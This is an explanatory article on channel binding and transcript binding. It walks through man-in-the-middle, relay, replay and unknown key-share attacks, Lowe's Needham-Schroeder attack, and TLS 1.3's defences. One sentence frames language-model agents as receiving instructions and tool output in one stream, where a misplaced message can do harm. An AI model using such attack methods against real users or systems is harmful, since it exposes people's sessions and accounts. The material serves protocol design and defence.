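# Channel binding and transcript binding: tying authentication, and instructions to AI agents, to the session they were made for

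## What it means to bind authentication to a channel

Channel binding ties a proof of identity to the encrypted connection that carries it, so that the proof fails on any other connection. Transcript binding, a related technique, ties a proof or a key to the exact messages that two parties have exchanged. Both guard against an attacker who takes a genuine proof from the session its owner made it for and presents it in another. Such attacks are possible because most software encrypts traffic in one layer and logs users in at a higher layer, and nothing connects the two automatically.

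### A login through a go-between

A mail program might log in to a mail server by opening an encrypted connection and then proving that it knows the user's password without sending it. The server sends a random number, called the challenge, and the program replies with a short code that it computes from the challenge and the password. If the program doesn't check carefully whom it has reached, an attacker on the same café network can answer in the server's place. The program then has a working encrypted connection to the attacker. The attacker opens another encrypted connection to the real server, receives a challenge and passes it to the program. The program returns the correct code, the attacker forwards it, and the server opens the mailbox to the attacker, who is at the other end of its connection.

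Both mechanisms worked correctly, but the combination failed because the code did not depend on which connection carried it. Each connection kept out everyone except its two endpoints. The password never left the user's machine, and the code was fresh and could be computed only with the password.

According to the standards document RFC 5056, *On the Use of Channel Bindings to Secure Channels* (Williams, 2007), a go-between can sit unnoticed like this if the lower layer authenticates nobody, or if nothing firmly links the identities at that layer to the ones in the login. A stricter check of the server's identity would have stopped the attacker in the café, but Williams also considers machines whose list of trusted authorities is too weak to rely on, and connections with little or no authentication.

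### The cryptography that the rest relies on

Two parties who hold the same secret key can encrypt their messages to each other and detect tampering. They can establish such a key over an open network with a Diffie-Hellman exchange. Alice and Bob both know a prime p and a number g. Alice picks a secret a and sends g^a mod p (the remainder after dividing g^a by p), and Bob picks a secret b and sends g^b mod p. Each then raises the number they receive to the power of their own secret, modulo p, and both get g^(ab) mod p. For example, if p = 23, g = 5, a = 6 and b = 15, Alice sends 8, Bob sends 19, and both compute 2. Real systems use numbers so large that an eavesdropper cannot feasibly compute the key from the values sent.

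An attacker who can replace messages, however, can choose the secret 13 and send 21 to both sides in place of the genuine values. Alice then computes the key 18 and Bob computes the key 7. The attacker can compute both keys, and so can decrypt each message with one and re-encrypt it with the other before passing it on. This is the man-in-the-middle attack, and an exchange without authentication has no defence against it.

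*An Analysis of TLS 1.3 and its use in Composite Protocols* (Hoyland, 2018) defines the other tools. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short, fixed-length digest, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same digest. A message authentication code, or MAC, is a tag that a holder of a shared key computes over a message, and only another holder of the key can check it. The mail program's code was a MAC over the challenge, with a key made from the password. A signature does a similar job with a pair of keys. The owner signs with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Key pairs can also be used for encryption, so that anyone can write a message that only the owner can read. A certificate is a statement, signed by an authority that the reader trusts, that a public key belongs to a particular name.

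Key derivation produces several independent keys from one secret by hashing the secret with a different fixed label for each purpose. Hoyland points out that a label inside a MAC also prevents an attacker from moving a message from one context to another, because a tag made under one label does not help the attacker forge a tag under a different one. Channel binding applies the same idea, but uses the identity of a live connection instead of a fixed label.

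Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects most web traffic, combines these pieces. Its current specification is Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, which came out in July 2026 according to the notice of RFC 9846 (2026) from the IETF, the body that issues internet standards. A TLS connection begins with a handshake. The client sends a random number, the algorithms it supports and its half of a Diffie-Hellman exchange, and the server answers with its choice of algorithms and its own half. From then on the two sides encrypt everything. The server sends its certificate, a signature over the handshake so far, and a Finished message, which is a MAC over the entire handshake. The client ends the handshake with its own Finished message.

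In TLS the server always authenticates itself, but client authentication is optional. Many applications therefore identify the user through a login that runs above TLS, and Rescorla leaves the designers of those applications to decide how to interpret certificates. Rescorla warns that a client that takes the public key from a certificate without validating the certificate is open to a man-in-the-middle attack, unless another mechanism ties the connection to an outside authentication. Rescorla lists channel binding as one such mechanism.

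### What the attacker can do

*The Logic of Authentication Protocols* describes the standard model of an attacker, which Dolev and Yao introduced in 1983. Every message between honest parties passes through the attacker, who can read, alter or redirect it, but can decrypt only with the right key. In *Entity Authentication and Key Distribution*, Bellare and Rogaway (1993) also let the attacker start any number of sessions with any of the parties, so the attacker can use answers from one session in another.

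The attacker may also be somebody with a valid account. The history of the 1978 Needham-Schroeder protocol, which Hoyland recounts, shows why this matters. Alice sends Bob a random number and her name, encrypted to Bob's public key. Bob returns her number with one of his own, encrypted to Alice's. Alice then sends Bob's number back, encrypted to his key, and each takes the exchange as proof of the other's identity. Burrows, Abadi and Needham published a proof of the protocol in 1990, but Gavin Lowe broke it in 1995.

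Lowe's attack requires Alice to open a legitimate session with the attacker. The attacker decrypts her opening message, encrypts it again for Bob and poses as Alice. He can't read Bob's reply, so he forwards it to Alice. She takes it for the attacker's own reply, decrypts it and sends back Bob's number, encrypted for the attacker. He decrypts the number, encrypts it again for Bob and passes it on, and Bob concludes that he has been talking to Alice. Lowe fixed this by adding Bob's name to Bob's reply, so that Alice would stop when she saw it instead of the attacker's name. The 1990 proof was correct for the attacker it considered, an outsider with no keys of his own. A reviewer who assumes that the attacker has no account will miss the same class of attack.

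### Channel binding

Williams defines channel binding as establishing that no man-in-the-middle exists between two endpoints that have authenticated each other at one layer but use a secure channel at a lower one. This means that the endpoints of the login are also the endpoints of the encrypted connection. To establish this, both sides check as part of the login that they hold the same binding value, which is data that identifies the channel.

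In the toy exchange, the connection on Alice's side had the key 18 and the one on Bob's side had the key 7. If the login code covers both the challenge and a digest derived from the connection's key, Alice produces a code that fits 18, while Bob expects one that fits 7. Bob will reject Alice's code if the attacker forwards it, and the attacker can't make a code that fits 7 without the password.

Channel binding grew out of the GSS-API, a programming interface for login methods. Its specification had a slot for channel binding data but did not explain the benefits at length. Williams's motive was largely performance. In network storage systems, moving encryption to a lower layer would let hardware speed it up, but this was safe only if the lower layer was known to end at the right machine. The term also appears in the Extensible Authentication Protocol (EAP), which authenticates devices that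 join a network. There it means checking whether the access server has given the device accurate information about itself. Williams concluded that no simple set of requirements could cover both meanings.

Binding values come in two kinds. A unique binding value identifies one connection and is never repeated for another. It must cover the key exchange and any negotiation and authentication used to set up the connection. An end-point binding value identifies one or both of the authenticated ends, for instance by the server's public key, and stays the same from one connection to the next. For SSH, the protocol that administrators use to log in to remote machines, Williams gives the session identifier as an example of a unique value and the server's host key as an example of an end-point value. TLS also has values of both kinds, including tls-unique, tls-server-end-point and tls-exporter. Whited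 defined tls-exporter for the current version of TLS in *Channel Bindings for TLS 1.3*.

Either kind would have exposed the attacker in the café, because the attacker's connections had different keys and the attacker's public key was not the server's. (Anyone can copy a certificate, but the copy is useless in a handshake without the private key.) The two kinds give different protection when the attacker shares an endpoint with the victim. Williams describes a computer whose many users all reach a file server through one encrypted connection. If the server lets clients resume earlier logins on any new connection with the same end-point value, one user can open a new connection from that machine, cite another user's login and be treated as that user. Williams proposes making at least the machine, and perhaps each user, authenticate and bind again on the new connection, or else keeping the channel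 confidential and the resumption tokens hard to guess.

A connection's identifier is unsuitable for channel binding if an attacker can give another connection the same one. In older versions of TLS, the server assigned each session an identifier. A man-in-the-middle could receive one from the real server and assign the same one to the victim, so both sides would see matching values on two different connections. Williams therefore requires that an attacker cannot easily force one channel's value to equal another's. Disclosing the value must also not weaken the channel. The login method has to report a failed comparison to the application, and the application must hold back confidential data until the binding is complete.

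### Transcript binding

The handshake that sets up the channel also needs protection, because a binding value is only as trustworthy as the exchange that produced it. The parties protect the handshake by binding to the transcript, the ordered record of everything they have sent and received. Each party hashes its own copy and uses this transcript hash to compute a signature, a MAC or a key. If the copies differ anywhere, the check fails. In the toy exchange, Alice sent 8 and Bob received 21. When Bob signs his transcript, the signature covers the 21, and Alice rejects it because her copy has an 8 there. In TLS, the server's signature and the Finished messages provide this check.

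Transcript binding inside TLS would not have protected the mail program, because the program never required the signature to come from the real server's key. The attacker could run two complete handshakes, one as a server to the mail program and one as a client to the real server, and the two ends of each handshake agreed on its transcript. Transcript binding protects the handshake itself, while channel binding ties a later authentication to the handshake's result. Both can use the transcript hash, which differs between any two runs with different parameters. Hoyland adds that a good binding value often needs more than the transcript, such as a secret that the two ends share, and that TLS derives its values from both the transcript and a shared secret.

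### Agreement as the goal

When you finish running a protocol, the other party should have taken part in a matching run, with you as its peer and the same keys and parameters. Lowe (1997), in *A Hierarchy of Authentication Specification*, split this goal into grades, which Hoyland restates. The weakest, aliveness, guarantees only that the other party has run the protocol at some time. Weak agreement adds that the other party believed it was running the protocol with you. Non-injective agreement adds that the other party was in the expected role and that you both hold the same values for a stated list of data. Injective agreement adds that each of your runs corresponds to a different run of theirs, which rules out replays.

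The café login does surprisingly well by this measure, because it achieves injective agreement on the challenge. The mail program ran the password protocol with the server as its intended peer, and both held the same fresh challenge. But the data they agreed on did not include the connection, which channel binding adds.

Bellare and Rogaway gave the first full mathematical definition of this goal, based on what they call matching conversations. They credit the underlying notion to earlier papers by Bird and colleagues and by Diffie, van Oorschot and Wiener. Two conversations match if every message that one party sends reaches the other unchanged and in order, and each reply is the next message the sender receives. A protocol is secure if both parties always accept when their conversations match, and if the probability that a party accepts without a matching partner is negligible, meaning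 that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/k as the key length k grows.

Their first protocol meets the definition in three messages. Alice sends a random challenge. Bob returns both names, her challenge and one of his own under a MAC, and Alice answers with her name and his challenge under a MAC. The challenges must be unpredictable, so a counter cannot be used. In any protocol with a fixed number of messages, whoever sends the last one cannot know that it arrived, so agreement for that party means that the other had matched every step up to then.

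Under this definition, an attacker who relays every message faithfully has done no harm, having "functioned just like a wire". The attacker in the café relayed the challenge and the code faithfully and still got into the mailbox, because the definition covers only the password protocol's messages and the damage came afterwards, on a connection outside it. Once the code depends on the connection, the attacker can still relay everything, including the encrypted TLS traffic itself, but then has no key to that traffic and cannot read it.

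A designer or reviewer starts by finding the places where a proof could be moved into another session. They then bind the handshake to its own transcript, and the login to a well-chosen value from the connection. They make the login fail if that value is missing or wrong, even where a proxy ends the encrypted connection before it reaches the server. They test this by trying to move a proof into another session and checking that the attempt fails. It makes sense to try the method on language-model agents only after these steps are done. These agents receive instructions, documents and the output of other programs as one stream of text, where a genuine message in the wrong place can also do harm.

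## How a proof of identity ends up in the wrong session

To find where a proof could be moved, a reviewer can take every message that carries a signature, a MAC or an encrypted secret and ask who made it, for whom, in which session, and at which point in that session. The receiver relies on all four answers, but some may come only from the message's surroundings, such as the connection it arrived on or a name written beside it. The reviewer therefore also has to check which answers the cryptography covers, for example by changing an answer, leaving the proof as it is, and seeing whether the receiver's check still passes. If it does, an attacker may be able to make the same change. This is called context splicing, where a genuine proof or message ends up in a session, or a place in a session, for which its owner did not make it.

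### Checking what a proof covers

The login code in the café was tied to one run of the login but not to the encrypted connection. It was tied to a single server only if the user had not reused the password at another. If the user had, a code made for one server would also have worked at the other, provided that the attacker could pass on the same challenge.

A signature over encrypted data shows who signed the data, but not that the signer knew what was in it. It therefore doesn't settle who made the message, though reviewers often assume it does. *Robustness principles for public key protocols* describes protocols that encrypt a message first and then sign the result. An opponent could remove the signature from such a message and replace it with his own, although he could not read what he was signing. The 1988 edition of X.509, the standard that defines certificates, had this flaw.

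Replay is the simplest way for a proof of identity to end up in the wrong session. An intruder records a message in one run of a protocol and plays it back in a later one, which *Attacking Authentication Protocols* (1996) calls a "freshness attack". *SIGMA* (Krawczyk, 2003), a paper on the design of key exchanges, gives a less obvious case. Suppose that Alice signs only her own Diffie-Hellman value, g^a. An attacker who ever learns one of her temporary secrets a can send the old g^a and its signature to anybody, compute the resulting key and pass for Alice without her signing key. To prevent this, Alice's signature must also cover a fresh value from the other party.

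A proof can also be accepted at the wrong point in a session. In one protocol that Krawczyk examines, both sides send messages of the same form, so an attacker can send each of Alice's messages back to her. If her software accepts sessions with itself, it completes the exchange without another party. Including a different label for each role in the MAC prevents this. Krawczyk also warns that published protocols usually show only a cryptographic core. Real protocols also negotiate options and carry extra data, and the designer must authenticate all of this.

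### A login relayed into the attacker's tunnel

The café attack depended on a mail program that did not check the server's identity. *Man-in-the-Middle in Tunnelled Authentication* (Asokan, Niemi and Nyberg, 2002) describes a relay attack that can work even if every client checks certificates properly. The paper studies a group of draft standards for logging in to networks. Operators wanted to keep login methods that already worked, such as SIM cards and one-time passwords. But EAP, the framework that carried these methods, did not protect the user's identity or the negotiation, and had no standard way to produce keys. The drafts therefore ran the old login, unchanged, inside an encrypted tunnel in which only the server had to prove its identity.

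In two of the drafts, Protected EAP (PEAP) and EAP-TTLS, the tunnel is a TLS connection from the user's device to a back-end server. After the login, the device and the server both derive the keys for the wireless link from the TLS connection's secret, and the server passes its copy of the keys to the access point. A third draft, PIC, builds its tunnel with a different protocol. At the end, the server sends the client a credential, such as a certificate or a secret key, that the client can later use to connect to a secure gateway.

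The example that Asokan and colleagues work through puts a mobile-phone login called AKA inside PEAP. The phone's SIM and the home network share a secret key. For each login, the home network produces a random challenge, a tag showing that the challenge is genuine, the response it expects, and two session keys. The phone checks the tag, computes the response and derives the same two keys. AKA authenticates both sides and produces strong keys, and Asokan and colleagues consider it well designed. The attack on the combination runs as follows:

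1. The attacker opens a PEAP tunnel to the back-end server, as any client may. The server asks through the tunnel who the user is.
2. The attacker poses as a mobile network to the victim's phone and asks for its subscriber number. The phone sends the number, and the attacker forwards it through the tunnel.
3. The server fetches the challenge, the tag, the expected response and the two session keys from the victim's home network. It sends the challenge and the tag through the tunnel.
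4. The attacker takes them out of the tunnel and passes them to the phone. The phone finds the tag genuine and fresh, and returns the correct response.
5. The attacker sends the response through the tunnel. It matches the expected one, so the server accepts the login.
6. The server derives the keys for the wireless link from the tunnel's secret and gives them to the access point. The attacker set up the tunnel, so he can derive the same keys, and he now has a connection in the victim's name.

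The response showed that the victim's SIM had answered this challenge, but the phone had never opened the tunnel through which the response was sent. AKA had also produced two keys that the attacker did not know. He could not have used the wireless link if it had depended on those keys, but PEAP did not use them. One draft for SIM logins over PEAP explained that if the tunnel supplied the keys, designers could add any other login method without working out a secure set of keys for each.

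*Man-in-the-middle in Tunnelled Authentication* (Asokan, Nyberg and Niemi, 2003, slides) lists three conditions for the failure: the same credential works both inside and outside the tunnel, the tunnel does not authenticate both sides, and the keys from the login are not used to protect what follows. The first condition matters most to a reviewer because it concerns a system outside the one under review. If the phone answered AKA challenges only inside a tunnel, it would ignore the false mobile network. The attacker would then have to offer the phone his own tunnel, and the phone could reject his certificate. A client that skips this check is open to attack even if it always uses a tunnel, as happened in the café.

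The old login could not detect whether it was running in a tunnel. The drafts presented this as an advantage, since nobody had to change the old methods. For a weak login, the tunnel could still be an improvement because it kept eavesdroppers out. For a strong one like AKA, Asokan and colleagues call the tunnel a step backwards, since AKA alone did not have this vulnerability. Dual use also weakens the privacy that tunnels were meant to add. The tunnel hides the user's identity from eavesdroppers, but an attacker with a false base station can still get the phone to reveal it.

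Asokan and colleagues worked from the message flows in the drafts and do not report running the attack on a live network. According to their slides, they told some of the people responsible for the drafts in October 2002, and there was general agreement that the problem was real, though not on how to solve it. Several of the drafts then changed. The mistake came partly from the framework, according to the slides, because it made all login methods look alike and hid whether a given method authenticated both sides or produced keys. The problem also extended beyond wireless networks. In the workshop version, *Man-in-the-Middle in Tunnelled Authentication Protocols* (2003), Asokan, Niemi and Nyberg name web logins inside TLS as the most common combination of this type.

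The slides describe three remedies. An operator could forbid the use of a credential outside the tunnel, but that loses much of the benefit of reusing it. The tunnel could authenticate the client as well, but a client that can authenticate this way has little need for the old login. Asokan and colleagues prefer to bind the two protocols together, for instance by deriving the final key from both the tunnel's key and the login's key. The attacker has only the tunnel's key, so it cannot compute the final key.

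### Sharing a key with the wrong person

In the relay attack, the attacker ended up with the keys to a working connection. An unknown key-share attack, which Krawczyk calls identity misbinding, does harm even though the attacker never learns the key. Two honest people share a key, but at least one of them is wrong about who the other is.

He illustrates it with a seemingly natural way to protect a Diffie-Hellman exchange from a man-in-the-middle. Alice and Bob each sign both public values, so an attacker can't substitute one of her own. The attacker, Eve, is a legitimate user with her own signing key and certificate, and she does not change the public values.

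| Step | The honest exchange | What Eve does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice sends Bob g^a | Lets it through |
| 2 | Bob sends Alice g^b, his name, and his signature over g^a and g^b | Lets it through |
| 3 | Alice sends Bob her name and her signature over g^b and g^a | Stops it, and sends Bob her own name and her own signature over g^b and g^a |

Eve can produce the last message because both values crossed the network in the open. Bob checks her signature against her certificate and finds it valid, as it is. Every check on both sides has passed, and the parties are left with these beliefs:

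| Party | Key held | Believes the key is shared between | The key is really shared between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | g^(ab) | Alice and Bob | Alice and Bob |
| Bob | g^(ab) | Bob and Eve | Alice and Bob |
| Eve | None | Alice and Bob | Alice and Bob |

The signatures show who signed and, through the fresh values, which exchange they belong to, but not whom each signer thought they were talking to. Bob's signature would have been the same whether he thought he was talking to Alice or Eve, so Alice could not tell from it that anything was wrong.

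Diffie, van Oorschot and Wiener published this attack in 1992, with an example that Krawczyk retells. Bob is a bank, and Alice and Eve are both customers. After the key exchange, Alice sends the bank an electronic cheque or digital cash, encrypted and authenticated under the new key. The bank believes it shares that key with Eve, so it credits the money to Eve's account. *Method for preventing key share attacks* (2001), a patent application, describes how this could happen. The customer's certificate contains the account number, and the deposit message doesn't otherwise identify the customer, perhaps to save bandwidth. The bank then pays into the account specified in the certificate it received during the handshake.

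Encryption kept Eve from reading or altering the deposit, and she couldn't compute the key. But the message didn't identify its sender, so the bank used the name from the handshake to decide whom to credit. The attack helps Eve only if the message benefits whoever the recipient thinks sent it. If Alice had sent an order to pay a bill, the bank would have charged Eve. A reviewer should therefore look for messages that benefit their sender, such as deposits, claims or submissions, and check whether each message identifies its sender.

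A reviewer who looks only at secrecy can easily miss this kind of flaw. Krawczyk lists three requirements for a key exchange: each party must be able to verify who its peer is, no outsider may learn anything about the key, and the two parties must agree on who shares it. He calls the last requirement consistency and considers it the one people often overlook. Under a common definition, a protocol authenticates a key if nobody except the intended partner can learn it. According to the patent application, this definition applies only when that partner is honest. Bob believes his partner is Eve, who is not honest, so a protocol can meet the definition and still be vulnerable to this attack.

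### Why proving knowledge of the key does not help

The station-to-station protocol (STS) of Diffie, van Oorschot and Wiener tries to stop this by making each side prove that it knows the new key, which Eve does not know. Each side encrypts its signature under that key, so Eve can't substitute a signature of her own. Krawczyk shows that Eve can still succeed if the certificate authority does not check that people who register a public key hold the matching private key. She registers Alice's public key as her own. When Alice sends her last message, Eve leaves the encrypted signature untouched and replaces only the name or certificate beside it with her own. Bob decrypts the signature, checks it with "Eve's" public key and accepts it.

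Another version of STS replaces the encryption with a MAC over the signature, computed under the new session key. A MAC is better proof that somebody knows a key, but the same attack works because Eve can forward both Alice's signature and MAC. Krawczyk describes an attack by Blake-Wilson and Menezes that succeeds even if the authority checks that Eve holds the private key. Eve intercepts Alice's last message and creates a new key pair whose public key verifies Alice's existing signature, so the signature passes as Eve's. She has the authority certify that public key while Bob waits, then forwards the message with the new certificate.

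With RSA, a common signature scheme, this is possible if users may choose their own public exponent. An RSA signature s on a message with hash h is h^d mod N, where d is the private exponent and N is part of the public key. Normally the signer uses d to compute s. Eve has h and s and needs to find a d that satisfies the equation. This is normally infeasible, but she makes it easy by choosing suitable primes and using their product as N. She then knows the private exponent, so she can pass the authority's check.

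According to the patent application, the attack needs an authority that issues certificates online and a network where delays are normal. Krawczyk calls its practicality debatable. The attack still shows that the protocol is not secure with every sound signature scheme, so a designer who relies on the protocol also has to rule out schemes that allow the attack.

Another variant includes the key g^(ab) in the signed data to prevent Eve, who does not know the key, from producing a valid signature. With RSA signatures, however, she can use Alice's public key to recover the hash from Alice's signature and then sign that hash herself. Photuris, an early proposal for securing internet traffic, used this variant.

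All these repairs show that somebody knows the key, but they do not tie that knowledge to a name. In the ISO key-exchange protocol, which Krawczyk presents as a sound alternative, Alice gives her name in the first message, and each signature covers the name of its intended recipient. If Eve replaces Alice's name with her own, Bob signs Eve's name and Alice rejects the signature. If Eve leaves the name alone, Bob expects a signature from Alice and rejects Eve's. The signatures must cover the recipient's name because if each party signed its own name instead, Eve could sign hers and the original attack would still work. Krawczyk's SIGMA protocols do use the sender's name, but they put it in a MAC that Eve cannot compute because she does not know the new key.

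Designers still run into this problem when they shorten messages. EDHOC, a key exchange for small connected devices, follows SIGMA but saves space by sending short identifiers that several keys may share. The receiver tries the candidate keys until one works. *Careful with MAc-then-SIGn* (2022) warns that a naive implementation of this search can allow identity misbinding if the attacker controls some of the users' keys.

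### The same mistake in internet calls

*Unknown Key-Share Attacks on Uses of TLS with the Session Description Protocol* (Thomson and Rescorla, 2021, RFC 8844) describes unknown key-share attacks on internet telephony and browser calls. To set up a call, two devices exchange descriptions in a format called SDP through a signalling service. Each description contains a fingerprint, a hash of the certificate the device will use for the encrypted media connection. The devices then run a form of TLS and check each other's certificates against the fingerprints.

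This procedure does not require a caller to hold the private key behind the fingerprint in the description, so Eve can copy Bob's fingerprint into her own description. If Alice sets up a call with Eve, and Eve steers the media traffic to Bob while he is expecting a call, Bob's certificate matches the fingerprint that Alice received. Alice then has an encrypted call with Bob but believes she is talking to Eve. As in the bank example, Eve does not learn the key.

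Thomson and Rescorla think the attacks are difficult to mount because Eve has to line up two calls and redirect traffic between them. Their remedy is for each device to include in the TLS handshake an identifier from the description it issued for the call. If a separate service vouches for the callers' identities, the device sends a hash of that service's statement. The other device compares the value with what it received during call set-up and breaks off if they differ. This check ties the key's use to one particular call or identity, whereas the fingerprint only tied the call to a key.

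### Lowe's attack and the missing name

In Lowe's attack on the Needham-Schroeder protocol, Alice mistook Bob's reply, {Na, Nb}, for the attacker's. The reply was encrypted for Alice and contained a random number from her, Na, and one from Bob, Nb. Alice used Na to match the reply to the session she had started, but the reply didn't identify its sender. She inferred that it came from the attacker because she had sent Na only to the attacker.

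Unlike in the key-share attack, the attacker here learns the secrets, which are the two random numbers. Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, points out that earlier writers had suggested using these numbers to authenticate later messages. If Bob is a bank, the attacker can include them in an order to move £1,000 from Alice's account to his own, and the bank will believe she sent it. He can therefore act with Alice's authority, whereas Eve could only take credit for what Alice had sent.

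Lowe's repair adds Bob's name to the reply. He presents it as an instance of Abadi and Needham's rule that if a message's meaning depends on someone's identity, it is prudent to put their name in the message. In 1995 he could only conjecture that the repaired protocol was safe. In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (1996), he used an automatic checker to show that it was secure in a small system, then proved that the result carries over to systems of any size.

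### A victim's session joined to an attacker's

Older versions of TLS allowed the two ends of a connection to run a new handshake inside it, called a renegotiation, for example so that a client could add a certificate. In 2009 researchers found that an attacker could open a connection to a server, send the beginning of a request, and then relay a victim's first handshake through that connection as a renegotiation. According to *Breaking and Fixing Token-based Web Authentication* (Bhargavan, 2016), the server joined the attacker's data to the victim's and treated both as coming from the victim. The fix cryptographically ties each new handshake to the previous one on the same connection, so a server refuses a victim's first handshake if it arrives as a renegotiation.

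The victim's handshake was valid, but it did not cover its place in the connection. The table compares this case with the other splices and lists the item missing from each proof.

| Splice | What the proof leaves out | Binding that closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of an old message | The current session | Cover a fresh value from the receiver |
| Reflection of a message to its sender | The sender's role | Use different labels or keys for the two roles |
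| Replacement of the signature on encrypted data | Whether the signer knew the contents | Sign first, then encrypt |
| Relay of a login into the attacker's tunnel | The channel | Make the login or the final key depend on the tunnel as well |
| Unknown key-share on a signed exchange | The intended peer | Sign the recipient's name, or put the sender's name in a MAC under the new key |
| Unknown key-share in an internet call | The call or identity for which the device is using its key | Carry a value from the call set-up into the TLS handshake |
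| Lowe's forwarded reply | The responder's name | Put the name inside the encrypted reply |
| Attacker's data ahead of a victim's session | The earlier handshake on the connection | Tie each new handshake to the one before it |

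## Binding a handshake to its own transcript

Authenticating the whole transcript is safer than fixing splicing attacks one at a time by adding a name or a fresh value, because the designer doesn't have to think of every missing item. A change to any message makes a check fail. TLS 1.3 does this by extending SIGMA, a design Krawczyk proposed in 1995 to replace Photuris.

### Signing the exchange and authenticating the name

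In SIGMA, Alice and Bob derive two keys from g^(ab). K_s protects their later traffic, and K_m is used only for MACs during the handshake. The two must be independent, so that nobody can learn anything about one from the other. The basic protocol has three messages:

1. Alice sends g^a.
2. Bob sends g^b, his name, his signature over g^a and g^b, and a MAC of his name under K_m.
3. Alice sends her name, her signature over g^b and g^a, and a MAC of her name under K_m.

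The signatures prevent an attacker from replacing the Diffie-Hellman values. Without them, Eve could run a separate exchange with each side. She would then know both MAC keys and could compute a valid MAC over any name.

The MACs prevent the unknown key-share attack. To replace Alice's name and signature with her own, as she did at the bank, Eve now also needs a MAC of her own name under K_m, a key she doesn't know. This protects Bob even if an authority has let Eve register Alice's public key as her own, because the MAC would still cover Alice's name.

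In the ISO protocol, each side must know the other's name before it can sign, so neither can check who it is talking to before giving its own name. This is a problem for a phone whose owner doesn't want to be tracked. In SIGMA, neither party signs the other's name, so Bob can prove his identity first and Alice can check it before sending hers encrypted. Krawczyk points out that no protocol can hide both names from an active attacker, since one side has to identify itself first. SIGMA also largely avoids leaving each party with signed evidence that the conversation took place.

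The MAC is still necessary when the names are encrypted. Some ciphers combine the message with a stream of secret bits using XOR, which flips a message bit wherever the stream has a 1. If Eve knows where Alice's name is in the encrypted message, she can XOR that part with the XOR of the two names. Bob then decrypts it and reads "Eve", even though she doesn't know the key. Krawczyk uses this trick to break a version of the station-to-station protocol that encrypts both the name and the signature.

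In *Security Analysis of IKE's Signature-based Key-Exchange Protocol* (2002), Canetti and Krawczyk analysed SIGMA in a model where the parties may not know each other's identity at the start. IKE, IPsec's key exchange protocol, uses a variant of SIGMA that puts the MAC inside the signed data to save space.

### The transcript hash and the keys in TLS 1.3

RFC 9846, the current text of TLS 1.3, replaces RFC 8446, and Rescorla describes it as a minor, backward-compatible update. It forbids reusing a Diffie-Hellman value on another connection and settles which hash to use with pre-shared keys. It also renames the "master" secrets to "main" secrets, but the labels below keep the old word because changing it would produce different keys.

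Both sides keep a running hash of the handshake messages:

```
Transcript-Hash(M1, M2, ... Mn) = Hash(M1 || M2 || ... || Mn)
```

The symbol || joins two strings of bytes. Each message begins with its type and length, and the hash includes both. If the hash covered only the contents, the messages "ab" and "c" would hash to the same value as "a" and "bc", and an attacker could move the boundary between two messages undetected.

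If the server asks the client to start again with another kind of Diffie-Hellman value, both sides replace the first ClientHello (the client's opening message) in the transcript with a short message containing its hash. The server can therefore discard the original and store only the hash, in a cookie that the client sends back.

The two sides use the transcript hash to derive keys:

```
Derive-Secret(Secret, Label, Messages) =
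    HKDF-Expand-Label(Secret, Label, Transcript-Hash(Messages), Hash.length)
```

HKDF-Expand-Label is the key derivation function. Its inputs are a secret, a label for the key's purpose, some context (here the transcript hash) and the length of the output. The secret comes from the Diffie-Hellman exchange, from a key that the two sides already share, or from both. The handshake produces these secrets in order:

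| Secret | Labels | Messages covered |
|---|---|---|
| Handshake traffic secrets, one for each direction | "c hs traffic", "s hs traffic" | ClientHello to ServerHello |
| Application traffic secrets, one for each direction | "c ap traffic", "s ap traffic" | ClientHello to the server's Finished |
| Exporter secret, from which applications obtain further values | "exp master" | ClientHello to the server's Finished |
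| Resumption secret, for later connections | "res master" | ClientHello to the client's Finished |

If the two sides disagree about a covered message, they therefore derive different keys, even before either of them checks a signature.

### CertificateVerify and Finished

After ServerHello, the server sends its remaining handshake messages encrypted. They include its certificate, followed by CertificateVerify, which contains a signature over these bytes:

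```
(byte 0x20, repeated 64 times)
|| "TLS 1.3, server CertificateVerify"
|| (byte 0x00)
|| Transcript-Hash(Handshake Context, Certificate)
```

The handshake context consists of every handshake message before the certificate. With SHA-256, a common hash function which has a 32-byte output, the signed data is 130 bytes long.

The 64 bytes of padding prevent an attack that reuses signatures from older versions of TLS. In those versions, the data the server signed began with the client's 32-byte random value, followed by the server's own 32-byte random value. An attacker posing as a client could therefore choose the first 32 bytes of what the server signed. The padding is as long as both values together, so the rest of the new format starts after the bytes they occupied. The text after the padding contains the word "server" in server signatures and "client" in client signatures, which distinguishes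 the two. The zero byte marks the end of the text.

The server then sends Finished, a MAC computed in two steps:

```
finished_key = HKDF-Expand-Label(BaseKey, "finished", "", Hash.length)

verify_data  = HMAC(finished_key,
    Transcript-Hash(Handshake Context, Certificate, CertificateVerify))
```

HMAC is a standard way to build a MAC from a hash function. BaseKey is the sender's handshake traffic secret, so the two sides use different keys. Finished serves as SIGMA's second step because it authenticates the sender's certificate under a key from the exchange. It also covers the signature.

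The client checks both messages and replies with its own Finished. If the server asked for a client certificate, the client first sends one and signs the transcript, which by then includes the server's certificate and Finished. A client signature made for one server therefore won't verify at another.

### What happens when an attacker changes one field

Suppose a client offers two ciphers, AES-256 and AES-128, and an attacker wants the connection to use AES-128. The attacker deletes AES-256 from the ClientHello and changes nothing else.

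1. The server sees only AES-128 and chooses it. The client accepts the choice because AES-128 was on its list.
2. Both sides compute the same Diffie-Hellman secret, since the attacker did not touch those values.
3. The client hashes a ClientHello with two ciphers and the server hashes one with a single cipher. Their handshake traffic secrets are therefore different.
4. The server encrypts its next message, and the client fails to decrypt it. The client must end the connection, and the error code for this is "bad_record_mac".

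The client detects the change before reaching the signature. To get further, the attacker must know the keys on both sides, so he must also replace the Diffie-Hellman values. If he sends 21 to both sides, as in the toy exchange, he shares a key with each and can re-encrypt the server's messages for the client.

Decryption now succeeds, but the signature does not match:

| | Client's transcript | Server's transcript |
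|---|---|---|
| Ciphers offered | AES-256, AES-128 | AES-128 |
| Client's Diffie-Hellman value | 8 | 21 |
| Server's Diffie-Hellman value | 21 | 19 |

The server signed the hash of the right-hand column, and the client checks the signature against the hash of the left-hand one. The check fails, so the client ends the handshake with a "decrypt_error". The attacker could have computed a valid Finished message for the client, because that requires only the key it shares with the client. Protection against this attack therefore depends on the signature and on the client's check that the certificate belongs to the right server. The server detects nothing wrong. If it doesn't request a client certificate, it has a working connection to an anonymous client.

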